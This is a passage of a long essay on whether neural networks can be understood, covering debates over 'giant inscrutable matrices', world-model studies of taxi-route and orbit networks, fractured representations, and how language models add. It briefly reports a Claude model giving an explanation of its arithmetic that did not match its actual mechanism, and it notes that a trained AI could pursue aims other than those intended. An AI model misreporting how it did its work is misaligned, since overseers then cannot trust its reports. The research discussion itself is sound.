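In the same year, Lillicrap and Kording accepted that the contents of a trained network are complicated, and looked for simple principles in the code that produces it. They conjectured that the rules by which a brain develops and learns may likewise be much easier to understand than its finished connections, so they recommended that neuroscientists study development and learning.

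Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, called neural networks "glass boxes" because people specify a network's architecture (the arrangement of its parts), its objective (what training rewards) and its learning rule, and can look up every weight. The researchers argue that a network seems opaque only to someone who insists that it must contain rules people can understand. They compare training to evolution, where a few principles explain how organisms come to fit their surroundings, but nobody can use those principles to predict what will live on Earth in a million years.

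They illustrated this with a network of about 180,600 weights, trained on 10,000 points from a sine wave, all with x between −5 and 5. The network predicted new points in this range almost perfectly, but its predictions outside the range were useless. A sine formula with a single adjustable number would have been right everywhere. They then replaced the wave outside the original range with an arbitrary wiggly line and trained the network on 30,000 points from the whole new curve. This time the network did well across the full range, while the sine formula would have failed on most of it.

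Hasson and colleagues think real tasks are more like the wiggly line. One face-recognition network learned from 200 million photographs of 8 million people. With so many examples, a new face nearly always resembles faces in the training data, so the network doesn't need a general rule about faces. They argue that any pattern inside a network that looks like a rule comes from the training data, and that the network doesn't use it as a rule.

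This last claim is too broad. Nanda and colleagues' ablations showed that the addition network did use its five frequencies. Hasson and colleagues have a stronger case about the limits of training data. The chess network, for example, lost most of its strength when the back-row pieces started in a different order.

Another difficulty with explaining a network by how people made it is the size of the training data. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020), a review, calls the data an "undeniably non-compact" part of any such explanation. ImageNet, the usual training set for vision networks, has more than a million photographs, and the review raises the question of whether an account of vision has to include all of them. A person who had the photographs and the training code could repeat the training, but would get another network they couldn't understand. As with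 Rule 30, they would know how to produce the result without knowing much about it. The review expresses hope for a shorter explanation that lists the essential properties separating weights that work from weights that don't.

Other researchers still find the view useful for explaining how an ability arises. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* uses it to explain how a newborn animal could learn to see by gradually adapting to the changing scene in front of it, with no built-in rules about objects.

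### "Giant inscrutable matrices"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers illegible AI dangerous. In 2022 he complained on Twitter about the 175 billion inscrutable numbers in GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. "Giant inscrutable matrices", meaning a network's tables of weights, became a stock phrase on LessWrong. According to *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), a LessWrong essay by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, the argument behind the phrase is that people can't understand or control systems made of such tables, so they should look for a way to build AI out of something else.

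Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled a chapter of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "Grown, Not Crafted". According to *Resources for Chapter 2*, the chapter's online companion, AIs are code running on computers, but they are unlike handcrafted software and violate many assumptions people make about inventions. Amodei says much the same. But this description leaves open whether anyone could have crafted an equally capable AI instead.

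Yudkowsky seems to think that good simple methods may exist but that people would need a long time to find them. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, he wrote that humanity lacks a "Textbook From The Future" with all the simple solutions that work. His example was the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that neural networks used for decades before researchers discovered that ReLU worked better. He thinks people could make advanced AI safe if they had a hundred years and unlimited attempts.

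ReLU shows that a simple improvement can go unnoticed for decades. But ReLU made networks work better, and Yudkowsky needs a change that makes AI safe. Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 is a closer example for legibility, because he found it far easier to read than the original. If he is right, networks from the 2010s were harder to read than they had to be, and they could have been made easier to read without abandoning matrices.

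Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, tried in 2025 to work out what alternative Yudkowsky had in mind. Replacing the matrices with a diagram of 175 billion unlabelled arrows wouldn't help, because "Node 484280985 connects to Node 687664334 with weight 0.034" is just as inscrutable. Using far fewer numbers, such as 175,000, doesn't look possible either. An average adult knows about 20,000 words, so there would be fewer than nine numbers for each word and everything the person knows about it.

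### Restricting how people build it

One reply to Byrnes came from computer security. Engineers who need a secure program restrict how they write it, because securing an arbitrary program afterwards is much harder. For example, it is easy to write a program that is certain to stop, such as one that repeats a step exactly ten times, but it may be impossible in practice to find out whether an unfamiliar program from the internet ever stops.

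Even a very simple procedure can behave in ways that are hard to prove. One such procedure starts with any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The Collatz conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and nobody had proved it when the security argument appeared in 2025. If training happened to produce a calculation like this inside an AI, people might never be able to prove what the AI would do. On this argument, people should build AI only with methods that can't produce such calculations.

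Others in the discussion pointed out that mathematicians had already proved quite a lot about the Collatz procedure. They had also checked every starting number up to 2⁷¹, which includes every whole number that fits in a computer's usual 64 bits. A limited result like this is sometimes all an engineer needs.

The argument is sound for ordinary software, but for AI someone first has to define the property to be proved. "This program stops" is precise, but "this network recognises cats" is not unless someone can define a cat in terms of pixels. Simon and colleagues remark that people invented deep learning because such definitions are so hard to write. Wilson Wu and colleagues could produce proofs for card-shuffling networks because each pair of shuffles has one right answer, which anybody can calculate.

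The restrictions must also allow a capable system to be built. Another participant argued that this matters less than people assume, because if AI built from logic would be safe and AI built from matrices would probably kill everyone, people should agree to use logic even though it works worse. That position is reasonable, but it depends on competitors keeping the agreement and on somebody showing that the logical system would be safe.

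### The sprinkler without its labels

Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, challenged the common assumption that systems based on logic or probability are easier to read than deep learning systems. Wentworth used a standard example from the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his theory of cause and effect. In the example, the season affects how often it rains and how often a sprinkler runs. Rain or the sprinkler can make the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery.

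Some invented numbers show how the model works. Suppose that on a summer day the sprinkler runs with probability 0.6 and it rains with probability 0.1, independently of each other. The pavement stays dry only if neither happens, so

chance of a wet pavement = 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64

If somebody disconnects the sprinkler, the chance falls to 0.1. All of this matches common sense, and the model seems completely transparent.

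Without the labels, the same model looks like this:

| With labels | Without labels |
|---|---|
| In summer, the sprinkler runs with probability 0.6 | When A = 1, B is on with probability 0.6 |
| In summer, it rains with probability 0.1 | When A = 1, C is on with probability 0.1 |
| The pavement is wet if the sprinkler runs or it rains | D is on if B or C is on |
| Whether the pavement is slippery depends on whether it is wet | E depends on D |

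The chance that D is on is still 0.64, and it still falls to 0.1 if somebody holds B off. But the model could now describe many different things. Wentworth points out that the same structure could describe how the season affects a person's bedroom temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work.

Wentworth argues that interpreting a model means connecting its internal parts to things in the world. A node's label plays no role in the calculation, so it can't make that connection. To find out whether a node represents rain, someone has to compare it with actual rain, just as they would compare a neuron with actual trees. He concludes that the two kinds of system are equally hard to interpret. He suggests that people may be lucky that deep learning won, because no one is tempted to think they understand an unlabelled neuron. McDermott had made a similar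 complaint in 1976 when he proposed renaming UNDERSTAND to G0034.

He is right that labels can be false. If the program learned its probabilities from a rain gauge that the sprinkler could reach, the node called "rain" would partly track the sprinkler. But connecting parts to the world is only half of understanding a system. The other half is knowing how the model gets from input to output, and the right-hand column still shows that A can affect E only through D, and that B accounts for most of the cases in which D is on. The 1986 symmetry network had no labels on its hidden units, but people could still work out its whole procedure because they knew what its inputs were and could follow its few weights.

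### Five unlabelled parts or a trillion

Byrnes agreed with most of this but thought the title of Wentworth's essay went too far. If a problem takes 5 unlabelled numbers in a probabilistic model and 5,000 in a neural network, it would be fair to call the network less interpretable. If it takes a trillion numbers in the probabilistic model and a quadrillion in the network, the network is still a thousand times bigger, but nobody can understand either. Byrnes suggested the milder claim that logical and probabilistic systems can be giant inscrutable messes too.

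The sprinkler model is readable partly because it has only five nodes. Byrnes expects a probabilistic model with general intelligence to have millions of nodes or more, inferred from data, which nobody would have time to label.

Another commenter argued that some of the advantage remains at any size. A model like the sprinkler one, called a Bayes net, comes with a known method for calculating probabilities. If researchers discovered that a trained network was using this method on a big Bayes net in its weights, that would be a huge advance, even if the net itself remained hard to read. Someone who starts with a Bayes net already knows that this is how it works. Wentworth partly agreed.

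A researcher who works on probabilistic programming, in which people write models as programs with random steps, offered a stronger reply. A learner can search among programs made only from parts that people chose for their meaning. For instance, Brenden Lake and colleagues built a system that learns handwritten characters as sequences of pen strokes, so whatever it learns about a new character is still described in strokes. The researcher added that people have written large, useful, readable models of the world, such as the Unity game engine, Pixar's software for simulating light, and a simulator for epidemics.

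These examples refute the claim that a useful model can't be readable. They are weaker evidence about general AI, because scientists already had good theories of the subjects they cover. Byrnes asked what would happen if the same approach had to cover the usual colour of tyres, the etiquette of wearing white after Labor Day and which inequality to try on a maths problem. Such a model might be a billion times more complicated than the one for characters, and he doubted that its structure would stay readable. The researcher conceded that readable parts might reduce performance on some tasks, such as detecting low-level visual patterns, but expected less of a problem with furniture, whose parts combine in regular ways.

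One commenter thought Wentworth should have blamed the "learning" in "deep learning" rather than the "deep", because a network is readable if somebody chooses what each neuron means and sets the weights accordingly. For example, GPT-6 Astra later wrote a readable Breakout network without training.

### Matrices or the world they describe

1a3orn defended the matrices that make up neural networks, arguing mainly that a network's representations suit whatever it learned from. Researchers have recovered algorithms from networks trained on arithmetic, and have found detectors for lines, curves and faces in networks trained on images. Language can describe anything that exists, did exist or could exist, so a model that predicts all kinds of text has to represent an enormous range of things. 1a3orn expects any system that predicts text as well as the best networks to be very hard to understand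 at first, whatever it is built from.

Nobody can test this directly without a different kind of system that predicts text equally well. But comparisons of systems on the same task suggest that the subject matter is only part of the explanation. Astra's Breakout network used far fewer weights than one trained on the same game, and Cammarata's two versions of InceptionV1 differed in legibility although they learned from the same photographs. A complicated subject probably requires some detail, but how people build and train a system also affects how much of it they can follow.

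1a3orn gives two further reasons for using matrices. General intelligence probably requires a huge number of simple connected units, because every intelligent animal has them and decades of work on other designs produced nothing comparable. Among the systems of this kind known to be possible, networks built from matrices are the easiest to study. Brain cells fire at irregular times, and even one connection's strength is hard to measure, whereas anyone with a copy of a network can read all its weights.

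The argument from animals is weaker than it looks. Crows and octopuses evolved their intelligence separately from humans, but they inherited nerve cells from distant common ancestors, so there were few chances for intelligence to evolve without them. The comparison with brains is convincing, but it shows only that networks are easier to understand than brains.

1a3orn also objects to the word "inscrutable". An astronomer in 1600 could have called the planets' movements inscrutable after looking at Tycho Brahe's tables of observations, but Kepler found his laws in those tables. This is a fair warning against giving up early, but planetary orbits happened to follow three short laws, and nobody knows whether a language model's weights follow similarly short ones.

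### Simple learners with complicated contents

Wyeth (2025), in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, considers the most attractive alternative, a short, elegant program for intelligence with comments explaining every step. He thinks such a program is possible, but that it would then learn and change itself until it looked like noise.

One of his reasons is a theorem that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, published in 2006. For any program that predicts the next digit in a string of ones and zeros, a second program can generate a string by running the predictor and always writing the opposite digit. The predictor is wrong about every digit of that string, although the second program is only slightly longer than the predictor. Every predictor therefore fails on some string that is barely more complex than the predictor itself, so a predictor that can learn all strings up to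 a certain complexity must be about that complex too.

The theorem is sound, but Wyeth's use of it is more speculative. The strings that defeat a predictor are designed to do so, and there is no reason to expect human writing to be like that. A complex predictor also doesn't have to be hard to understand. Wyeth further argues that perfectly compressed information looks like noise, because any visible pattern would allow more compression. That is true, but people have found curve detectors and numbers arranged in circles inside trained networks, so the networks' compression is evidently far from perfect.

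In the comments on Wyeth's essay, Byrnes asked whether the source code of this elegant AI would contain the fact that tyres are usually black. If it did, it would also have to contain millions of similar facts and their exceptions, such as muddy tyres, and it would become another Cyc. If it didn't, the code would have to describe a method for learning such facts. That method might well be simple and readable, but GPT-3's learning method was too.

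In a later discussion, someone else raised a third possibility, that the learning method could store each concept in a known format, with a known use, even if it ended up with a billion of them. Nobody could read them all, but a person could look up "tyre" and see what the system had stored about it and how it used that information. This would be a real improvement on GPT-3. Cyc allowed something similar, but people had written most of its knowledge by hand. Nobody has built a learning system that stores concepts this way and comes close to the abilities of a modern language model.

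Wyeth also doubts that an elegant program would be safer. Its makers would know what they trained it to do, but it could end up with a different aim. Developers know that a language model's training rewards predicting text, for example, but they can't infer from this what the finished model will try to do. Wyeth still expects that a better understanding of intelligence would help people choose safer objectives.

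### Opaque knowledge with readable goals

Some people would accept an AI whose knowledge they couldn't read if they could read the part that makes decisions. The Go program AlphaGo is partly split this way. *Limits to Legibility* describes its search as naturally legible because it consists of sequences of board positions that anyone can follow. Its neural network supplies something more like a feeling about how promising a position is. People could therefore follow part of AlphaGo's reasoning, though not the most important part.

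For safety, the goals would be the most important part. As one participant in the 2025 discussion recalled, MIRI's early plan was to write an AI's goals directly into its code and prove mathematically that it would keep them while it improved itself. Under this plan, it would not matter how inscrutable the AI's knowledge became. Another participant hoped to start with a trained network instead, find separate knowledge and goals inside it, and replace the goals with ones people had written. The model for this separation is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that no real computer could run. In AIXI, one part predicts what will happen and a separate reward determines what the agent tries to achieve.

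The main difficulty is that goals refer to things in the world. "Keep people healthy" is readable English, but the AI would have to apply it using its own concepts of people and health, which are in the part nobody can read. If its concept of health differed slightly from ours, a very capable AI could pursue the written goal with terrible results. Unusual beliefs could have the same effect. An AI that wants only paperclips might do almost anything if it came to believe it lived in a simulation whose operators would make real paperclips in return.

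It is also unclear whether trained networks have separate parts for knowledge and decisions. A participant argued that language models mix the two together, and that the features involved in reasoning can't be separated out. Anthropic's later experiments with the J-space suggest this was too pessimistic, because they showed some separation between reasoning and fluent speech. Nobody has shown a similar separation between a model's knowledge and its goals.

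### A theory of how networks learn

Simon and colleagues return to the idea that the simple principles are in the training process. They note that nothing about this process is hidden, since researchers can record every weight and gradient, and they see complexity as the main obstacle. They call the theory they expect "learning mechanics". Unlike Hasson and colleagues, they don't think the architecture, objective and learning rule are enough, and also want a theory of the structure in the data.

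Simon and colleagues' best evidence includes a rule that engineers already use. The fraction of the gradient that works best for each training step (the doubling example used 0.05) normally gets smaller as networks get wider. Theorists studied infinitely wide networks and worked out how to rescale a network so that the best fraction stays nearly the same at every width. Engineers can now find this fraction on a small network and use it for a large one. Simon and colleagues admit that the mathematics doesn't fully explain why this works so well at realistic sizes.

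They also cite signs that different networks learn similar things. Image generators with two different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. As language models improve, their internal representations become more like those of vision models, though how much depends on how researchers measure similarity. If networks mostly reflect the structure of their data, a theory developed for one network should apply to many.

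With such a theory, people could predict how well a network will perform, decide how to train it and perhaps predict which kinds of structure will form inside it. But Simon and colleagues accept that the theory would be too low-level to explain what those structures mean on its own. They compare it to physics, the study of features and circuits to biology, and the study of a model's goals and personality to psychology, and think people will need all three. Some critics say that decades of work should already have produced a theory. Simon and colleagues reply that modern networks are recent and that major sciences usually took several decades to develop.

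One of Simon and colleagues' open problems could bring the two sides together. Researchers widely believe that training favours simple functions, but nobody has a precise definition of simplicity that holds for deep networks in general. The problem is whether such a definition exists, and whether simplicity in that sense requires the readable features and circuits that people have found. If it does, engineers might be able to tell from a training method whether its networks will be readable. They could then use only methods that produce readable networks, as the security argument recommends, without having to write down what the networks know.

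## Networks that predict well without the expected principle, from 2024

Any such theory would also have to explain why some networks do a task well without following the principle a person would expect. Since 2024, researchers have looked for that principle in networks trained on data from something well understood, such as a street map or the law of gravity. A network has a world model if it represents whatever produced its data and uses that representation to make predictions. Two prominent studies found networks that made excellent predictions without a coherent world model, though later work has explained part of that result.

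### Taxi routes and a broken map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers to give driving directions in Manhattan. Each training example lists a starting point, a destination and a series of compass directions, one for every street the taxi takes. Real taxi records give only the endpoints, so the team generated the routes between them. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with street lengths slightly altered to imitate traffic, and another from random wandering.

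The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of endpoints. For all three networks, nearly every predicted turn was legal, and a probe identified the taxi's current intersection from the activations at least 91% of the time.

A high rate of legal moves can be weak evidence that a network has learned to track the board. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random can make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

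The team therefore used a stricter test, which checked whether each network allowed the same continuations after two routes that reached the same intersection and had the same destination. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, and the one trained on random wandering scored 0.50.

They also tried to draw the map that the wandering network's routes implied, adding a false street only when the true ones couldn't account for a route. Some streets on the resulting map pointed the wrong way or passed over other streets. Random mistakes alone would not explain this, because when the team added mistakes to correct routes at the network's error rate, the map came out much closer to the real Manhattan.

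The weakness showed up when the networks had to handle detours. The researchers replaced some of each network's turns with the legal turn it had rated least likely. When they replaced 1% of turns, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 66%, and at 10% it fell to 6%. The wandering network still produced 51% valid routes when they replaced 75% of turns.

### The map inside the network

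Vafa and colleagues had drawn their map from the routes the network produced. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, instead examined the inside of the network trained on random walks and found an accurate map of Manhattan.

They averaged the network's activations at each intersection to get a typical pattern for it. By comparing new activations with these patterns, they could identify the taxi's position at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections. Then, when a taxi was one move from its destination, they replaced the pattern for its intersection with that of another intersection, also one move from the destination but in a different direction. In 93% of 200 tests, the network then chose the move that would be right from the new intersection. It never did so without the replacement, and did so in only 8% of cases when they inserted the pattern of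 a random intersection.

The network also represents the direction of the destination, which Beckmann and colleagues call its goal compass. When they removed the compass, the network still made legal moves but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

The researchers attribute the bad routes to superposition. The patterns for more than 4,500 intersections mostly lie within 244 dimensions, so they overlap. Late in a long ride that is still far from its destination, the signal for the current intersection weakens. The pattern for another intersection can then become stronger, and the network may choose a turn that exists only at that other intersection. Such situations made up 0.1% of the positions in ordinary rides and 5.4% in the test. Many mix-ups are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns. When the researchers strengthened the signal for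 the correct position, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the score on the test of shared continuations rose from 0.52 to 0.69, still well short of perfect.

The argument in this reply holds only for the wandering network. By the same measure, the researchers could reliably identify just 12.7% of intersections in the network trained on shortest routes. Vafa and colleagues' probe had done better with that network, but it counted positions rather than intersections and used a different method to read them. The network did keep track of direction, and apparently that and a partial record of the streets are enough to find the shortest route under normal conditions. The network that was best at the practical task therefore had the worst map, and this seems to be mostly because of the routes it was trained on.

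### Orbits and the inductive-bias probe

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained those ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and his law also applied to falling objects and tides.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems to see whether it would learn Newtonian mechanics. It predicted positions almost perfectly, including in solar systems outside its training data. To find out what the predictions were based on, the researchers developed an inductive-bias probe, which tests which assumptions guide a network's learning when it is given a few examples of something new. Unlike most probes, it doesn't read activations.

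A counter on a row of five squares shows how it works. The counter starts on square 1 and can move left, move right or stay. A network learns to continue sequences of legal moves, and the question is whether it keeps track of the square. The procedure is:

1. Toss a coin for each square to label it 0 or 1.
2. Take a copy of the network and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further, on 100 move sequences labelled according to the square where each one ends.
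3. Use this copy to label new sequences.
4. Repeat with new coin tosses and a fresh copy, 100 times in all.
5. Compare the labels that the copies gave to pairs of sequences.

"Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end on square 2, so every copy should give them the same label. "Right" and "right, right" end on different squares, so their labels should differ in about half of the copies. No single answer is correct for an unfamiliar square, and the test measures only whether the network treats sequences alike when they end in the same place. All the transformer's predicted moves were legal, but on a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (perfect), it scored 0.48 for treating the same square alike and 0.68 for telling different squares apart.

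For orbits, the labels are simple functions of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities instead of the square. The fine-tuned networks often gave similar answers for very different orbits and different answers for nearly identical ones.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on a planet and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Newton's law is

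F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. In five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, all of them nonsense. One was

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

A simple learner that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in all five samples.

A planet's own mass hardly affects its path, so the path doesn't reveal how strong the force on it is. The team partly addressed this problem by including two known force values from each test path in the fine-tuning data. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and again got a nonsensical law.

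The probe's results for the board game Othello raise a more serious doubt. A transformer trained on millions of Othello games scored no better on the probe than one with random starting weights. Yet the trained transformer learned new tasks about the board much better. When judging which player has more pieces, for example, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the untrained one. It had evidently learned something useful about the board that the probe missed. However, Vafa and colleagues report that, across different types of network, higher probe scores went with better results on such tasks.

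They also found that networks fine-tuned to reproduce the Othello board often got it wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. They suggest that the networks group positions with the same legal moves. The wandering taxi network does this too, but Beckmann and colleagues showed that it can still have an accurate map.

### Kepler, then Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure with gravity to the way the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and used a separate symbol for each, so nothing in the input indicated that neighbouring symbols stood for neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues could recover the order and spacing of the symbols only roughly from the trained network. Gravity depends on distance, and a network that represents positions poorly can't calculate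 distances accurately.

They then trained transformers that received coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors now built up and sometimes sent the planet into the sun, so the researchers added noise to the earlier positions during training to make the networks more robust. With this change, the networks predicted orbits better than versions that used symbols.

These networks still didn't learn Newton's law. A network with access to the last 100 positions represented the size and shape of the ellipse, which a linear probe could read with a score of 0.998 out of 1. The score for the force was lower, at about 0.9. When the network had access to only the two latest positions, the pattern reversed, with 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

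The arithmetic of motion explains why the limit helps. For short time steps,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Suppose a planet circles the sun at a distance of 1, in units where the sun's pull causes an acceleration of 1 at that distance, and the time step is 0.2. The planet is now at (1, 0), and one step ago it was at (0.980, −0.199). If it moved in a straight line, it would next reach (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull shifts it back by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which is on the circle. A network given only two positions has to compute the pull to predict the next one correctly, whereas a network given half the orbit can continue the curve.

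The network therefore did not discover Newtonian mechanics unaided. The restriction gave it an important part of the theory, that the planet's future motion depends only on its present position and velocity. The network still had to learn how the force varies with distance.

Liu and colleagues regard the network with the longer view as a mere curve-fitter, even though it predicted orbits better, which seems too harsh. "Planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus" is a short statement that holds for planets Kepler never observed, so it is a principle, though a less general one than Newton's. A network can lack the principle researchers hoped for and follow another that suits its task better. However, the probes show only that the network contains the properties of the ellipse. Liu and colleagues did not change those properties to see whether the predicted orbit changed too.

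Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, criticise the inductive-bias probe because fine-tuning changes a network's weights and so can destroy what the probe is supposed to detect. They repeated the orbit experiment, but left the trained network unchanged and fitted a linear probe to its activations. In solar systems outside the range of the training data, the linear probe's estimates of the force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw positions and 0.05 for the predictions of a fine-tuned network. A formula fitted to the estimates from the activations contained 1/r², but with a messy remainder.

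Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In simulations of exploding stars, the networks predicted poorly, and linear probes recovered little information about total energy from the networks. Full fine-tuning still produced estimates that had a correlation of 0.71 with the true energy, probably because the network learned to estimate it then.

Internò and colleagues attribute the damage to narrow data, because every star in the fine-tuning set they examined had the same mass. That can't be the whole explanation, since the larger test that produced the five nonsensical laws included stars of many masses. The two teams also asked different questions, and a network may contain enough information to estimate the force without using it when it learns a new task. The evidence so far suggests that the orbit network represented gravity approximately, but not in a form that it readily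 applied to new problems.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

A network can also be poorly organised internally even when its output is perfect. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a point's coordinates and its distance from the centre and outputs the point's colour, so running it on every point produces the whole picture.

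One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. The program then made random changes to the networks that generated them, sometimes adding neurons or connections, and showed the visitor the next generation. Kumar and colleagues made the other network by rearranging the Picbreeder network into ordinary layers, replacing its weights with random ones, and training it with gradient descent until its picture matched the original.

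Every neuron has an activation at every point, so the researchers could display each neuron as a picture too. In the Picbreeder network, the left and right sides of these pictures match from an early layer onwards, and different neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the pictures are irregular patchworks, and the symmetry appears only at the output.

The researchers then varied single weights. In the Picbreeder network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink, while the rest of the picture still looked like a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture in ways that made no sense to a person. The results were similar when they changed many weights together in random directions and when they used more standard neurons. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes the same contrast for a butterfly that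 Picbreeder visitors also bred.

Kumar and colleagues call the disorder a fractured entangled representation. A representation is fractured if separate mechanisms handle a single idea, such as the shape of both sides of a face, and entangled if mechanisms that should be independent affect each other. They hypothesize that conventional training for a fixed goal tends to produce such representations, possibly even in large models. They fear that this makes it harder for models to learn new things or to handle subjects with little training data.

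The comparison clearly shows that the same function can have an orderly or a disorderly mechanism. Nobody designed the orderly network. Visitors to Picbreeder chose pictures they liked and never saw the networks, let alone arranged them. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like a skull, and later networks built on that symmetry. The evolutionary program does not guarantee order either, because when researchers in 2011 gave it a Picbreeder image as a fixed target, it produced larger, more bloated networks. Kumar and colleagues therefore suspect that the indirect route to the skull mattered more than the use of evolution. (Changing goals also made evolved logic circuits more orderly.)

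But these are tiny networks that each produce one image. Training covered every point of the picture, so the network could fit the two sides of the skull separately without losing accuracy. Language models can't be trained on every possible sentence, so they have to rely on regularities for the rest. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a network trained on many skulls might find the symmetry. The choice of example also favoured Picbreeder, since people tend to like symmetrical pictures and the skull was one of the site's notable finds. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find orderly solutions even on this kind of task, within a narrow range of depths and patterns of connection.

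For large models, Kumar and colleagues rely mostly on odd mistakes as evidence. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers to get 9, but answered 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They infer that it used different mechanisms for stationery and animals. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. But right answers don't prove that a network uses a single mechanism, as the skull shows, so researchers have to look inside it.

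### How language models add

In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues traced arithmetic in several open language models to a fairly small set of neurons, each of which responds to a simple pattern and makes matching answers more likely. For example, one neuron might respond when the answer lies between 150 and 180, and another when it ends in a certain digit. No single neuron can add, but together they usually make the right answer the most likely. The team called this a bag of heuristics, or rules of thumb. They did not find a short procedure for addition like the ones programmers use or the column-by-column method most children learn. Kumar and colleagues cite the result as evidence of fracture.

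In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark described addition in language models as trigonometry. The models they studied represent a number as a point on a helix. The helix combines a straight line for the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. To add, a model combines the helices for the two numbers into one for their sum, much as the network for modular addition combined its circles. Activations rebuilt from the helix formula could largely replace the real ones, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not work out exactly how the neurons turn two helices into one.

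In the same year, Anthropic traced how one of its Claude models adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths. One estimates the total at about 92 by combining a number near 40 with a number near 50. The other works out the last digit exactly, getting 5 from 6 and 9. Together they give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the textbook method of carrying the one. Lipton had warned about misleading after-the-fact explanations of this kind.

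These accounts conflict less than they seem to. On the circle that repeats every ten numbers, each unit is 36°, so the number 36 is at 6 × 36° = 216° and 59 is at 9 × 36° = 324°. The two angles add up to 540°, which is the same direction as 180°, the position of every number that ends in 5. The circle gives the last digit and the straight part of the helix gives a rough size, the same two pieces of information that Anthropic's paths combine. A neuron that responds to one stretch of the line would look like a rule of thumb about size, and one that responds to part of the circle would look like a rule about the last digit.

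Researchers still disagree over whether the neurons carry out one general calculation or a collection of local ones that happen to cover most sums. Nikankin's team reached a different answer from Kantamneni and Tegmark, though both groups studied some of the same models, including GPT-J, an open model from 2021. As with the card-shuffling networks, a fuller description might include both kinds of calculation.

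Anthropic's work also provides some evidence against fracture. The features that add last digits, one of the two parts of Claude's method for addition, were also active well outside ordinary sums, for example where a model could work out the year of a journal volume by adding the volume number to a starting year. This reuse would be surprising if every subject had its own arithmetic, as Kumar and colleagues fear.

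A person can also state the method briefly: estimate the total, work out the last digit, and choose the number that fits both. This implies that if the estimate is wrong but the last digit is right, the answer should be off by a multiple of ten. The method is unfamiliar as a way to add on paper, but people can understand it easily.

### Fractured understanding

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, gives a philosophical account of understanding that could cover such mixed results. He says a system understands a property of its subject if its internal model tracks real regularities, is connected to the subject by stable rules, and supports reliable predictions. A regularity is real if a description of it is shorter than a list of the data and predicts better than chance. Understanding therefore comes in degrees, and pure memorisation doesn't qualify as understanding.

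Freeborn argues that, on this definition, neural networks often understand what they model. But they typically use variables that don't match the natural ones, don't explicitly reduce complicated facts to simpler ones, and rely more on many locally reliable fragments than on a few general principles. He calls this the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis.

One of his examples is a network that learned the shape of a hilly surface. It has 697 weights and was trained on 262,144 points, so it has compressed the data considerably. The formula for the surface uses cosines and exponentials, but the network builds the surface from flat pieces, each with its own linear formula. It predicts the heights approximately, although nothing in it corresponds to the terms of the surface's formula.

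Addition in language models fits this description fairly well, particularly in Nikankin's account. Freeborn warns, though, that language models need separate treatment, because one has to ask what they understand about language before asking what they understand about the world. The orbit network also fits, because it represented the force roughly and applied no consistent law when researchers fine-tuned it.

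The wandering taxi network fits less well. It uses one map of the whole city throughout, and its mistakes come mostly from losing track of its position rather than from having its knowledge in pieces. The networks that learned modular addition are clearer exceptions, because one method covers every pair of numbers. Liu and colleagues' orbit networks show that whether a network's variables match the natural ones depends on which description people consider natural, such as Kepler's ellipse or Newton's force.

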